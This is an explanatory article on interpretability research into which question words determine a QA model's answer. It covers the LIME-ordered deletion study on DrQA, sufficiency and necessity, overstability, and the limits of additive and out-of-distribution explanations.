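# Which parts of a question determine a question-answering model's answer

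## Question-answering models, and what it means for words to determine an answer

Question answering is a task in natural-language processing in which a program receives a question in ordinary words and returns an answer. Most such programs today are neural networks, which learn the task from many thousands of worked examples. Since 2016, researchers have tested these models by deleting words from the question and checking whether the answer changes. The answer often stays the same, sometimes even when only one word remains. The implications of this result depend a good deal on what else the model received and on what a researcher means by saying that certain words "determine" the answer.

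### The task

In most of these experiments, the model receives a question q and a context c, which may be a passage of text, an image, a table or a list of answer options. One can write the model as a function f that returns an answer a = f(q, c).

A question may be about a passage, an image or a table. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give the example of a passage about weather, which describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) mention a question about an image, "What kind of store is this?", with the answer "bakery". Pasupat and Liang (2015) published 22,033 questions about Wikipedia tables in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. In *Did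 the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) discuss one that fits a table of Olympic results, "which nation earned the most gold medals?"

In extractive question answering, the model selects a span, or stretch of words, from the passage. The image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined chooses among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. Their table model assembles a short program, much like a database query, and runs it on the table. Each model picks the highest-scoring span, answer or program, even when the question is a fragment.

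### Datasets and scores

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is the main source of passage questions in this literature. Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) to write up to five questions on each paragraph of 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. They encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph. Version 1.1 has 87,599 questions for training and 10,570 in a development set, which researchers keep out of training and use to test models. Every question has an answer in its paragraph.

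That guarantee makes the task easier than it looks. As *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out, a model can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports the answer. The paper's dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 unanswerable questions, each with a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a 1937 whaling treaty, but doesn't name the treaty. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" therefore has no answer there, and the Act is the plausible wrong one. On such questions a model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. In deletion experiments, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can decline to answer a one-word question, while a model trained only on version 1.1 cannot.

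Researchers score SQuAD answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer is identical to a human's reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the model's answer has two. Precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. When several people supplied reference answers, the best match counts, so a second reference of "the monsoon trough" would raise both scores to 1.

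The corresponding dataset for images is *VQA*, short for Visual Question Answering. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, three for each. They told workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and that nobody could answer without the picture. Ten other people answered each question. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of those people who gave the same answer, so matching three or more gives full marks. Nearly 90% of the answers are a single word.

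### How the DrQA reader picks a span

Two deletion studies are central to this subject, and both ran their SQuAD experiments on the same model. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) removed question words in an order set by LIME, a method that scores each word's importance. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which keeps removing the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same.

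Their shared model is the reader component of DrQA, a system that Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built to answer questions from the whole of Wikipedia. The reader turns each word of the passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Part of the vector encodes the word itself, its grammatical role and its frequency. Another part ties it to the question: three yes-or-no entries record whether the same word occurs there (as written, in lower case or in dictionary form), and a further block blends the vectors of the question's words, with more weight on those most similar to the passage word. A recurrent network, which processes text word by word, runs over the passage in both directions and produces a vector p_i for each position i. A second network does the same for the question, and a weighted sum of its outputs gives one vector **q**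 for the whole question. Two classifiers then score every position as a possible start or end:

$$P_{start}(i) \propto \exp(\mathbf{p}_i \mathbf{W}_s \mathbf{q}), \qquad P_{end}(i) \propto \exp(\mathbf{p}_i \mathbf{W}_e \mathbf{q})$$

Training sets the values of the matrices W_s and W_e. The reader returns the span with the highest product of start and end probability among spans that end no more than 15 tokens (words or punctuation marks) after they start. It scored 70.0% exact match and 79.0% F1 on the SQuAD test set.

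This arithmetic doesn't require a complete question. If the question is one word long, that word takes all the weight in **q**, the blended block becomes identical at every position in the passage, and the reader still ranks the spans and returns the best one. Because the probabilities compare positions within a single passage, high confidence means that one span scores well above the others there, which can happen even when the question makes no sense to a person.

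### Sufficient subsets and necessary words

Some of a question's words form a *sufficient subset* if the model still returns its original answer when the question is reduced to those words, in their original order, with the context unchanged. A *necessary word* is one whose removal from the full question changes the answer. Both definitions compare the model's new answer with its original one, whether or not the original was right, whereas exact match and F1 compare the model's answer with answers given by people.

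The full question is always sufficient, and larger subsets are generally more likely to be sufficient (*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, 2025), so researchers look for small ones. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use a stricter definition of sufficiency. The model's confidence must stay above a threshold, no smaller part of the subset can be enough to keep it there, and each missing feature is replaced with an average value instead of being deleted. Because such choices are part of the definition, a subset that is sufficient under one of them may not be under another.

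Whether the answer changes is a yes-or-no matter. *Leave-one-out importance* is a graded measure, the fall in the model's confidence when one word goes. In the form that Feng and colleagues use, with the context written in, it is

$$I(w_i) = P(y \mid q, c) - P(y \mid q_{-i}, c)$$

where y is the model's original answer and q₋ᵢ is the question without its i-th word. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the word's importance is 0.25. The word may still not be necessary, since y may remain the top answer at 0.55. Importance can also be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who scored words by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, noted that erasing some words improves a model's decision. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision, which extends necessity from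 single words to groups.

An invented example shows the difference between sufficiency and necessity. The passage reads: "Ada Lindqvist designed the bridge in 1931. Tomas Reyes painted it in 1950 for 900 pounds." Suppose a model behaves as follows.

| Question given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did it cost in pounds? | 900 pounds |
| cost | 900 pounds |
| What did it in pounds? | 900 pounds |
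| When was the bridge painted? | 1950 |
| painted | Tomas Reyes |
| When was the bridge? | 1931 |
| When painted? | 1950 |

In the question about money, "cost" alone is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because the model returns the same answer from "pounds" when "cost" is removed. In the question about the date, "painted" is necessary, because the model returns the wrong year without it. The word is not sufficient, because the model returns a person when given only "painted", but the pair "When painted" is sufficient.

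Carter and colleagues describe the same contrast with functions that behave like logical OR and AND. An OR function has several separate sufficient subsets, while an AND function has only one, which combines all the parts. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies the idea to whole inputs of vision-language models. It labels the attribution "either" if each of two inputs alone reproduces the answer the model gives when it has both, and "both" if neither does.

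A sufficient subset must contain every necessary word if adding back any of the missing words never changes the answer. Suppose such a subset leaves out a word w. Adding back all the other missing words gives the full question minus w, and the answer is still the same, so w was not necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses the term "super sufficient" for subsets that stay sufficient under every addition. With neural networks, a sufficient subset is not guaranteed to have this property. The model may give its original answer on a fragment, a different answer on a longer fragment, and the original answer again on the full question.

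### Overstability

The word "overstability" comes from work on altered passages. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) called a reading model overstable when its output stays the same after an edit changes the meaning of the text. In their example, a model treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent to a sentence about Tesla moving there in 1880. They contrasted this with oversensitivity in image classifiers, where noise too faint for a person to see changes the output. Mudrakarta and colleagues extended the idea of overstability from passages to questions.

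Deletion fits the notion of overstability less neatly than substitution does. Dropping "the" from a question does not change its meaning, and people who type "capital France" into a search engine expect a sensible reply. An unchanged answer is evidence of overstability only if the shortened question has a different meaning, which a person has to judge. A model is therefore not necessarily defective just because a subset of the question's words is sufficient to determine its answer.

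### Three claims about the words in a question

Reports of deletion experiments tend to move between three claims without distinguishing them. Basaj and colleagues, for instance, go from identifying the words that suffice for an answer to concluding that the model "does not really encode what we want to ask", but the steps in between need their own evidence.

The existence claim is that the model gives the same answer when it sees only some subset of this question's words. A single run on a shortened question can establish it. Failure to find such a subset proves little, because a ten-word question has 1,022 non-empty subsets short of the whole and most searches try only a fraction of them. A careful experimenter also runs the model on an empty question. If the answer is still the same, the context was enough to produce it, and it can't be attributed to the words that were kept. Mudrakarta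 and colleagues left such cases out when they computed word importance for their image model.

The broader word-class claim is that keeping only one fixed kind of word, such as nouns or question words like "who" and "when", preserves the model's answer to most questions. To test it, researchers have to choose the rule before they see which deletions preserve the answer, apply it to a whole sample and report how often the answer stays the same. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines a suitable measure, the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance of a given outcome when the input meets a given condition. Here the condition would be "only the nouns remain" and the outcome "the original answer". Researchers also need to compare this rate with the rate for the same number of randomly chosen words. Subsets found by searching each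 question separately cannot test the claim, because each search could keep any words that happened to preserve the answer. If question words appear in many of these subsets, that may be because nearly every question has one.

The reliance claim is that these are the words the model uses when it processes the full question. This is a claim about faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what drives the output, and it is by far the hardest to support. In the example above, "cost" was sufficient, but the model may have relied on "pounds" when it answered the full question. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) points out that one prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets, that many search methods return only one, and that side effects of deletion can make a subset look sufficient when it does not reflect the model's decision process. Evidence for reliance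 has to come from the full question, for example from changing one word and keeping the rest, or from models in which the experimenter has planted a known dependence and can check whether the method finds it.

One-word questions are also off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's output on such inputs depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights, because it had no similar data to learn from. They grant that, for a given trained model, removing words is clearly what changed the output. Their objection therefore leaves the existence claim intact but makes the reliance claim, which concerns what the model learned to treat as evidence, harder to defend. Their remedy is to include shortened inputs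 in training so that fragments are no longer off-distribution. But a researcher who wants to know about a model already in use then learns about a retrained version of it instead.

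## The LIME study: removing question words until one or a few remain

In a three-page workshop paper from November 2018, Basaj and colleagues wanted to know whether people who type keywords instead of full questions could use a system trained on SQuAD. They removed words from questions one at a time, in an order set by LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and reported that DrQA could still answer correctly with over 90% of a question's words removed. Because LIME's order determines which shortened questions DrQA receives, the results are hard to interpret without knowing how LIME works.

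### How LIME scores words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes). LIME uses the classifier's outputs, without access to its internals.

1. Write the text as a row of ones, one for each word. Changing a one to a zero deletes that word.
2. Make many shortened copies. For each copy, choose at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
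3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to one chosen class.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original text.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, counting the heavier copies more. Its coefficients are the words' scores.

In symbols, x is the original text, z a shortened copy and z′ the row of ones and zeros for that copy. Here f(z) stands for the probability of the chosen class, not for the answer itself. The linear model g(z′) = w · z′ adds up the coefficients of the words that are present. LIME looks for the g that minimises

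$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum is the weighted squared error of the linear model. D is a distance between texts (Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance), and σ sets how fast the weight falls as copies get further from the original. The term Ω(g) limits the length of the explanation by being zero if at most K words have non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick K words with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those words by least squares.

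In an invented example, the query is "bridge cost" and the class is the passage word "900". The model gives that class a probability of 0.8 on the full query, 0.6 on "cost" alone and 0.2 on "bridge" alone. Coefficients of 0.6 for "cost" and 0.2 for "bridge" reproduce all three probabilities, so those are the words' scores. A negative coefficient would mean that a word's presence makes the class less likely. The probabilities from real models rarely add up exactly, and then the weights determine which copies the linear model fits best.

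Those weights are higher for copies that keep more words. With cosine distance, a copy that keeps m of n different words is 1 − √(m/n) from the original. If the question has ten different words and σ is 0.5, a copy with nine words gets a weight of 0.99, one with five words gets 0.71 and one with a single word gets 0.15. LIME scores therefore mainly describe how the model behaves on nearly complete questions, but Basaj and colleagues used them to find very short ones.

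### From scores to root questions

A reader such as DrQA selects a span from the passage and has no fixed set of classes, so Basaj and colleagues treated each word of the passage as a class. The number of classes varies with the passage. They kept the passage constant, had LIME delete words only from the question, and read the coefficients for one class, the first word of the reference answer. They do not say which of DrQA's outputs supplied the class probabilities, but the start probability is the natural candidate.

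They then deleted the words one at a time, from lowest coefficient to highest, and ran DrQA on each shortened question until one word was left. The root question is the shortest version that still gave a right answer. This procedure tests only nine shortened versions of a ten-word question, so it may miss a shorter one that works. Deletion also continued after wrong answers, so some versions longer than the root question may have failed.

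The scores are taken from the reference answer, so words with negative coefficients are those that make the start of the true answer less likely. These words are deleted first, so the early deletions tend to push DrQA towards the right answer, using information that the model does not have. In the input reduction of Feng and colleagues, the model's own prediction determines the order of deletion, not the reference answer.

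The scores can also be for a word that DrQA did not choose. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and DrQA returns "monsoon trough", which Basaj and colleagues would accept. LIME then measures which question words raise the probability that the answer starts at "movement", although DrQA's answer starts at "monsoon".

The order is not fully stable either. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling as a source of uncertainty in its explanations, and two words with similar coefficients could swap places on a second run. Basaj and colleagues do not report the number of samples, any repeat runs, or the value of K. If K was smaller than the number of words in a question, several words would have tied at zero, and some other rule must have decided which of them was removed first.

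### The Grand Canyon question

In the study's worked example, DrQA answers the question "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" with "sedimentary". It gives the same answer after five words are deleted, leaving "type of rock Grand Canyon", and after four more are deleted, leaving only "type", the word with the highest coefficient.

The first half of this reduction is unsurprising. "Type of rock Grand Canyon" is a good search query, and a person with the passage would easily answer it. The step from five words to one is puzzling because "type" does not indicate what the question is about.

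Basaj and colleagues suggest that a short passage on one topic is likely to mention just one "type" of anything. This passage does not fit that explanation well, because the version in Stanford's *SQuAD2.0* mentions basaltic lava flows, volcanic and intrusive rocks and a gneiss as well as sedimentary rocks. The word "type" does not occur in the passage, and the blended block is the same at every position for any one-word question, so "type" can't contribute by matching a particular place in the text.

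A likelier explanation is that "type" signals the form of the answer. Other questions on the same geology article ask what type of microscope petrologists use (petrographic), what type of gradients faulting forms (topographic) and what type of correlation geologists once used to date rocks (stratigraphic). In each case, at least one reference answer is a single adjective before a noun in the passage. If the training questions follow the same pattern, "type" alone would favour spans like "sedimentary". It would also favour "volcanic" and "intrusive", so something else must have led the model to choose "sedimentary". Because the procedure always leaves at least one question word, it cannot rule out that the model would have given the same answer from the passage alone.

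Repetition may also have helped, since "sedimentary" occurs three times in the passage and the scoring compares words, not positions. DrQA would get credit for any of the three, including the one in a sentence about areas "much more geologically complex" than the Grand Canyon's undisturbed layers.

### What the root questions contain

Basaj and colleagues inspected 800 examples and analysed the questions that DrQA had answered correctly. The share of words removed is skewed towards high values, so for many questions most of the words could be removed. The "over 90%" figure is the top of the range, not an average, and it largely follows from question length. Cutting a ten-word question to one word removes exactly 90%, so any longer question that can be cut to one word exceeds that share.

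They also counted the most common kinds of root question:

| Kind of root question | Share |
|---|---|
| A question word ("who", "what" and so on), with or without other words | 51% |
| One word of any kind | 32% |
| One noun | 18% |
| "who" | 16% |
| A question word and one other word | 13% |
| "what" | 12% |
| Seven or more words | 10% |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to 100%. The "who" and "what" rows probably count all root questions that contain those words. If they counted only one-word questions, those two rows and the single-noun row would total 46%, but only 32% of root questions have one word.

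It also follows from the table that about 58% of root questions have two to six words, many more than have only one. If 18% are single nouns, then at most 14% can be a lone question word. Another 13% are a question word with one other word. A question word therefore survives with two or more other words in at least 24% of all root questions, and fragments of that length may well express a recognisable question.

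About half of root questions (49%) have no question word, so in those cases DrQA could find the answer without a word indicating whether it was a person, a date or a place. Still, question words seem to survive more often than expected by chance. If every question had ten words, one of them a question word, and words survived at random, a root question of k words would contain the question word k/10 of the time. Assuming four words for root questions in the middle group and eight for those in the longest, the expected share is 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.58 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.8, or about 34%, compared with the 51% observed. This is a rough estimate, since real questions vary in length.

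Basaj and colleagues also noticed questions that DrQA got wrong at first but kept answering correctly after one or more deletions. They give no count of these questions, but take them as a sign that some dependencies between words remain, even though in their view performance does not depend on grammar. Part of the effect probably comes from the deletion order, which first removes the words that count against the true answer. But these cases are also evidence that the deleted words mattered, since deleting words that DrQA disregarded would not have changed its answer.

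### How lenient scoring and missing comparisons affect the results

An answer counted as right if it shared at least one word with the reference. Basaj and colleagues give the example of a question asking what Luther removed to make the Bible's books more accessible. The reference is "impediments and difficulties", and DrQA returned those words plus nine more, ending with "without hindrance". Precision is 3/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, while exact match is 0. Counting this answer as right is sensible because DrQA found the correct place but stopped too late.

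Worse answers can also pass under the same rule. As stated, the rule makes no exception for words like "of" and "the", so a span from the wrong sentence could pass because it shares a preposition with the reference. The answer can also change during the deletions. DrQA might give the exact reference on the full question and a twelve-word span containing it on the root question, and both would count. A root question is therefore not always a sufficient subset.

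Such a rule would sometimes reward a blind guess. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) reports that SQuAD 2.0 passages average 120 words and answers average 3. In a passage of that length, a three-word span at a random position overlaps a three-word answer about 4% of the time, and a span of 16 words, about the longest that DrQA can return, does so about 17% of the time. Both figures are well below the 32% of root questions with one word, and most of DrQA's answers are probably much shorter than 16 words. But a trained reader selects names, dates and noun phrases more often than random guessing would. If a passage mentions two people, a reader that picks either one in response to "who" will be right half the time.

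A lenient rule is unlikely to be the main reason the questions became so short, because a strict one can also produce very short questions. Feng and colleagues required the model's answer to remain exactly the same span after each deletion, and their reduced SQuAD questions averaged only 2.27 words. They tried more deletions at each step, though, so the two sets of lengths are not directly comparable.

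A more serious gap is that Basaj and colleagues did not delete words at random to see how often DrQA still answered correctly. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether "type" survived because LIME found an influential word or because most words in the question would have worked as well. Ribeiro and colleagues had compared LIME with a random choice of words when they tested it on product reviews, and also with a procedure that greedily removes the most influential words.

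A follow-up gives partial evidence that LIME's top word matters. Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018), in *Are you tough enough?*, took questions that DrQA had answered correctly and, in each, replaced the word that had the highest LIME coefficient with a random one. DrQA still answered 43% of the questions correctly, so the top word was often important to the full question, but not always necessary. The researchers did not replace a low-scoring word in the same way, so the experiment does not measure how much better LIME's choice is than an arbitrary one.

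An empty-question baseline matters for similar reasons. Sen and Saffari tested BERT, a later and stronger language model, on several datasets with only the first word of each question and then with no question. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, F1 was 31.8 with the first word and 30.4 with no question, against 58.7 with the full question. Both low scores include some credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, but the first word still added only 1.4 points. A researcher who tested only the one-word questions would have wrongly attributed nearly all of the 31.8 to that word.

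Basaj and colleagues analysed only questions that DrQA answered correctly. These were probably easier questions, in which several clues indicate the same span. We can infer little from their results about the questions DrQA got wrong. If its wrong answers also stayed the same when question words were deleted, that would suggest that DrQA selects a span based on a few words whether or not the span is right. If they changed readily, short root questions would more likely be a feature of easy questions.

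No one asked people to answer the root questions. Basaj and colleagues judge that these contain too little information to be valid questions in a real setting, which is plausible for "type" but less so for a seven-word fragment. Feng and colleagues did test people on their own reduced SQuAD questions, and F1 fell from 80.58 on the originals to 31.72. The reduced questions had lost most, but not all, of the information people need.

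### Whether DrQA ignores grammar

Basaj and colleagues conclude that question-answering models "disregard grammar and syntax", and that the models recognise specific words and associate them with the answer. Their results support only the narrower claim that DrQA can often find the right answer without a grammatical question. A person can also understand "type of rock Grand Canyon" without grammar, but that doesn't mean they ignore grammar when they read a complete sentence.

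To find out whether DrQA uses grammar when it is present, an experimenter would have to change a question's grammar but keep its words. For example, "Who did Edison hire?" and "Who hired Edison?" have nearly the same words but different answers. Deletion leaves the remaining words in their original order, so the study does not test word order.

DrQA's design makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it. The features that link passage words to the question ignore the order of the question's words, which can affect the answer only through the recurrent network that reads the question. DrQA could therefore answer many questions by matching words, but the recurrent network could also distinguish hiring Edison from being hired by him.

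*Does it care what you asked?* (Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues, 2018) offers better support than the LIME study for the claim that DrQA disregards words people consider important. In its experiment, reversing, negating or replacing the verbs in SQuAD questions left DrQA's answer unchanged in 90.5% of cases. The questions stayed close to full length, so shortening cannot explain the unchanged answers.

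## What LIME assumes, and which conclusions depend on it

Basaj and colleagues used LIME only to decide which word to delete next, then ran DrQA on every shortened question. DrQA itself gave the answer "sedimentary" to the question "type", and it would have answered that question the same way even if LIME's scores had been random. The claim that DrQA gives the same answer on some small subset of a question's words therefore does not require LIME to be faithful.

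The claim that "type" drives DrQA's answer to the full question assumes that LIME's ranking describes how DrQA processes that question. Claims about the length of root questions, or the kinds of words in them, depend partly on the ranking. The root questions are real, but another ranking would have produced different ones, some of them shorter. How far to trust the ranking depends on how well LIME's assumptions hold for questions.

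### Whether the effects of words add up

A sum of single-word scores cannot represent words that work only in combination, or words that can replace one another.

Suppose a model answers the Grand Canyon question correctly if "type" is present, or if "rock" and "Canyon" both are. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the question has only these three words and the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all subsets are equally likely and equally weighted, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. The output is always 1 with "type" and is 1 in one case out of four without it, so the coefficient of "type" is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The model is right in three cases out of four with "rock" and in two out of four without it, so the coefficient of "rock" is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. "Canyon" has the same coefficient as "rock". The constant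 term is 0, so LIME's prediction for each subset is the sum of the coefficients of the words present.

| Words kept | Model's output | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| rock | 0 | 0.25 |
| Canyon | 0 | 0.25 |
| rock, Canyon | 1 | 0.50 |
| type | 1 | 0.75 |
| type, rock | 1 | 1.00 |
| type, Canyon | 1 | 1.00 |
| type, rock, Canyon | 1 | 1.25 |

The fit accounts for 73% of the variance in the outputs, but it predicts 1.25 for the full question, where the true value is 1. Deleting words in LIME order removes "rock" and "Canyon" and leaves only "type", and the model answers correctly at every step. This procedure never tests the pair "rock Canyon", which is also enough for a right answer and is much closer to what a person would need. A researcher who concluded that the model relies on "type" would miss half of its behaviour.

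Leave-one-out importance does no better here. All three words score zero, because the model still answers correctly when any one of them is removed. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure for passages given to large language models. In its example, the context contains a genuine sentence with a television release date and a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either barely lowers the probability of the answer, so both look unimportant.

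LIME does not treat all subsets equally. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies the standard software, in which every number of deletions, from one word to all of them, is equally likely. The kernel width ν, which corresponds to σ/√2 in the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, is 0.25 by default. Under the paper's formulas, the coefficients for the invented model are about 0.82 for "type" and 0.59 for each of the other two words, and the fit predicts 1.67 for the full question. If the three words belong to a ten-word question and the other seven have no effect, the coefficients become 0.55, 0.21 and 0.21, with about 0.01 for each of the seven. The ranking and the root question stay the same in both cases, but the sizes of the scores change a good deal even though the model still answers by the same rule.

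Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the number of shortened copies grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. With a very wide kernel, and up to a constant factor and small errors, the value for word j is

$$\beta_j \approx E[f(x) \mid w_j \in x] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} E[f(x) \mid w_k \in x]$$

where d is the number of distinct words in the text, x is a random shortened copy, f(x) is the output on it and E is an average. A high score means that the output tends to be higher on fragments with this word than on fragments with some other word. It is a fact about a large collection of fragments, and the step from there to the full question needs a separate argument.

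One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models has the same form as the invented one. It outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave "food" the highest coefficient, "about" and "everything" high ones, and the other words nearly zero. They reasonably count this as a success, because LIME picked out the words that matter. But the three coefficients don't show that "food" is enough by itself, while "about" and "everything" only have an effect together.

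Additivity is also doubtful in general for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that a simple transformer cannot represent an additive model of its input words, apart from trivial cases. Their proof uses inputs that repeat a single word different numbers of times. In an additive model, each repetition shifts the output by that word's weight. A transformer's attention mechanism instead takes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the output stays constant. The proof ignores word position, but their experiments found the same mismatch in practical models.

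This theorem rules out an exact additive description, but an additive description could still be a good approximation for the fragments of one question. The theorem also doesn't cover DrQA, which is a recurrent network. However, DrQA builds its question vector with weights that sum to one, so deleting a word increases the weight of all the others. A word's effect therefore probably depends on the other words in DrQA too.

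In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured how well LIME's approximation holds. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They then masked random sentences of the articles, recorded how probable the model's original answer remained, and computed R², the share of the variation across masks that an explanation predicts. For inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, LIME's R² was 0.38. Adding scores for pairs of sentences raised it to 0.63, and adding scores for combinations of up to four raised it to 0.84. SPEX, their own method for finding the important combinations, reached 0.87.

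LIME's low figure comes from adding up the effects of single sentences, not from its preference for nearly complete inputs. An additive fit without that preference, on the same kind of random masks as in the test, also reached 0.38. But Kang and colleagues masked the articles and left the question whole, so the figure may be quite different for question words. It also depends on the task and the length of the text. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, where a classifier judged the sentiment, LIME reached 0.83.

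In a case study that comes closer to question words, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so pulling the lever is pointless. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which like LIME gives each word one score, assigned the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX attributed much of the error to the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which is typical of the famous version of the puzzle. That explanation is plausible, and no list of single-word scores could express it. Comparison with human judgements offers only limited help in checking such combinations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations for HotpotQA are a flat set, with no "and" or "or" between the items.

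### Whether answers to fragments are informative

LIME explains the model's answer to the full question using its outputs on questions unlike those it was trained on. Hase and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a blank token and compares the two outputs. The blank never occurred in training, so the explanation depends largely on the model's random starting weights. A one-word question is a milder case, because the word is familiar and only the question's form is unusual.

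Their experiments show roughly how large the problem is. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each with different random seeds. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the SNLI dataset), and the other was to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways and measured accuracy. Cutting the tokens out, which is also how LIME usually treats text, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the reviews by up to 4.72 points more than hiding the same tokens from the attention mechanism did. Both methods remove the same words, so this difference must come from how unfamiliar the input is to the model.

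Their remedy, training on fragments, made a much larger difference. It raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on intact inputs by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Much of the harm from deletion apparently came from the inputs being unfamiliar to the model rather than from the loss of information.

Hase and colleagues searched for small sufficient subsets, which are sets of tokens, between 5% and 50% of the input, that preserve the model's confidence in its original prediction. For ordinary BERT models on SNLI, a random search found subsets that left confidence 1.5 points higher on average than the full input did. For models that had trained on fragments, the best subsets from the same kind of search left confidence 15.4 points lower than the full input did. Small sufficient subsets were easy to find in the ordinary models partly because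 those models had never learned from fragments. If the same is true of questions, some of the root questions that Basaj and colleagues found would no longer be sufficient for a DrQA trained on shortened questions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that inference. First, training on fragments had little effect on the sufficiency results for the other datasets. Second, when an input combined a question and a document, Hase and colleagues never removed any part of the question, because it normally determines how the model should process the document. Their figures therefore concern documents, reviews and sentence pairs. A question is a small and unusually important part of the input, so removing part of it could well have a larger effect.

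The distortion can also have a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe missingness bias, a shift in how often a model chooses each class when parts of the input are missing. Suppose a multiple-choice model picks option A for 25% of complete questions, but for 60% of questions with half their words removed. Largely because of this shift, many fragments will seem sufficient if the model's original answer was A, and many words will seem necessary if it was C. Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed, so a LIME fit, which pools copies with few and many deletions, mixes biases of different sizes.

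Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a simple linear correction to its outputs, preferably a separate one for each deletion rate. This reduced the bias in tests that included Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, so retraining may not be necessary. But they fit the correction so that the answer to a damaged input matches the answer to the intact one. The rate at which the two answers match would therefore partly measure the effect of the correction. The training used by Hase and colleagues has a similar drawback, since it pairs fragments with the labels of complete inputs.

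*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model fill each gap with new words. This avoids fragments such as "movie bad", which deletion makes from "The movie was bad". On three text-classification tasks, a measure of how well the scores agreed with the words people had marked as important was 34% to 135% higher than for ordinary LIME. That makes the explanations more plausible to people, but it doesn't show that they match what drives the classifier, which may rely on different words than people do.

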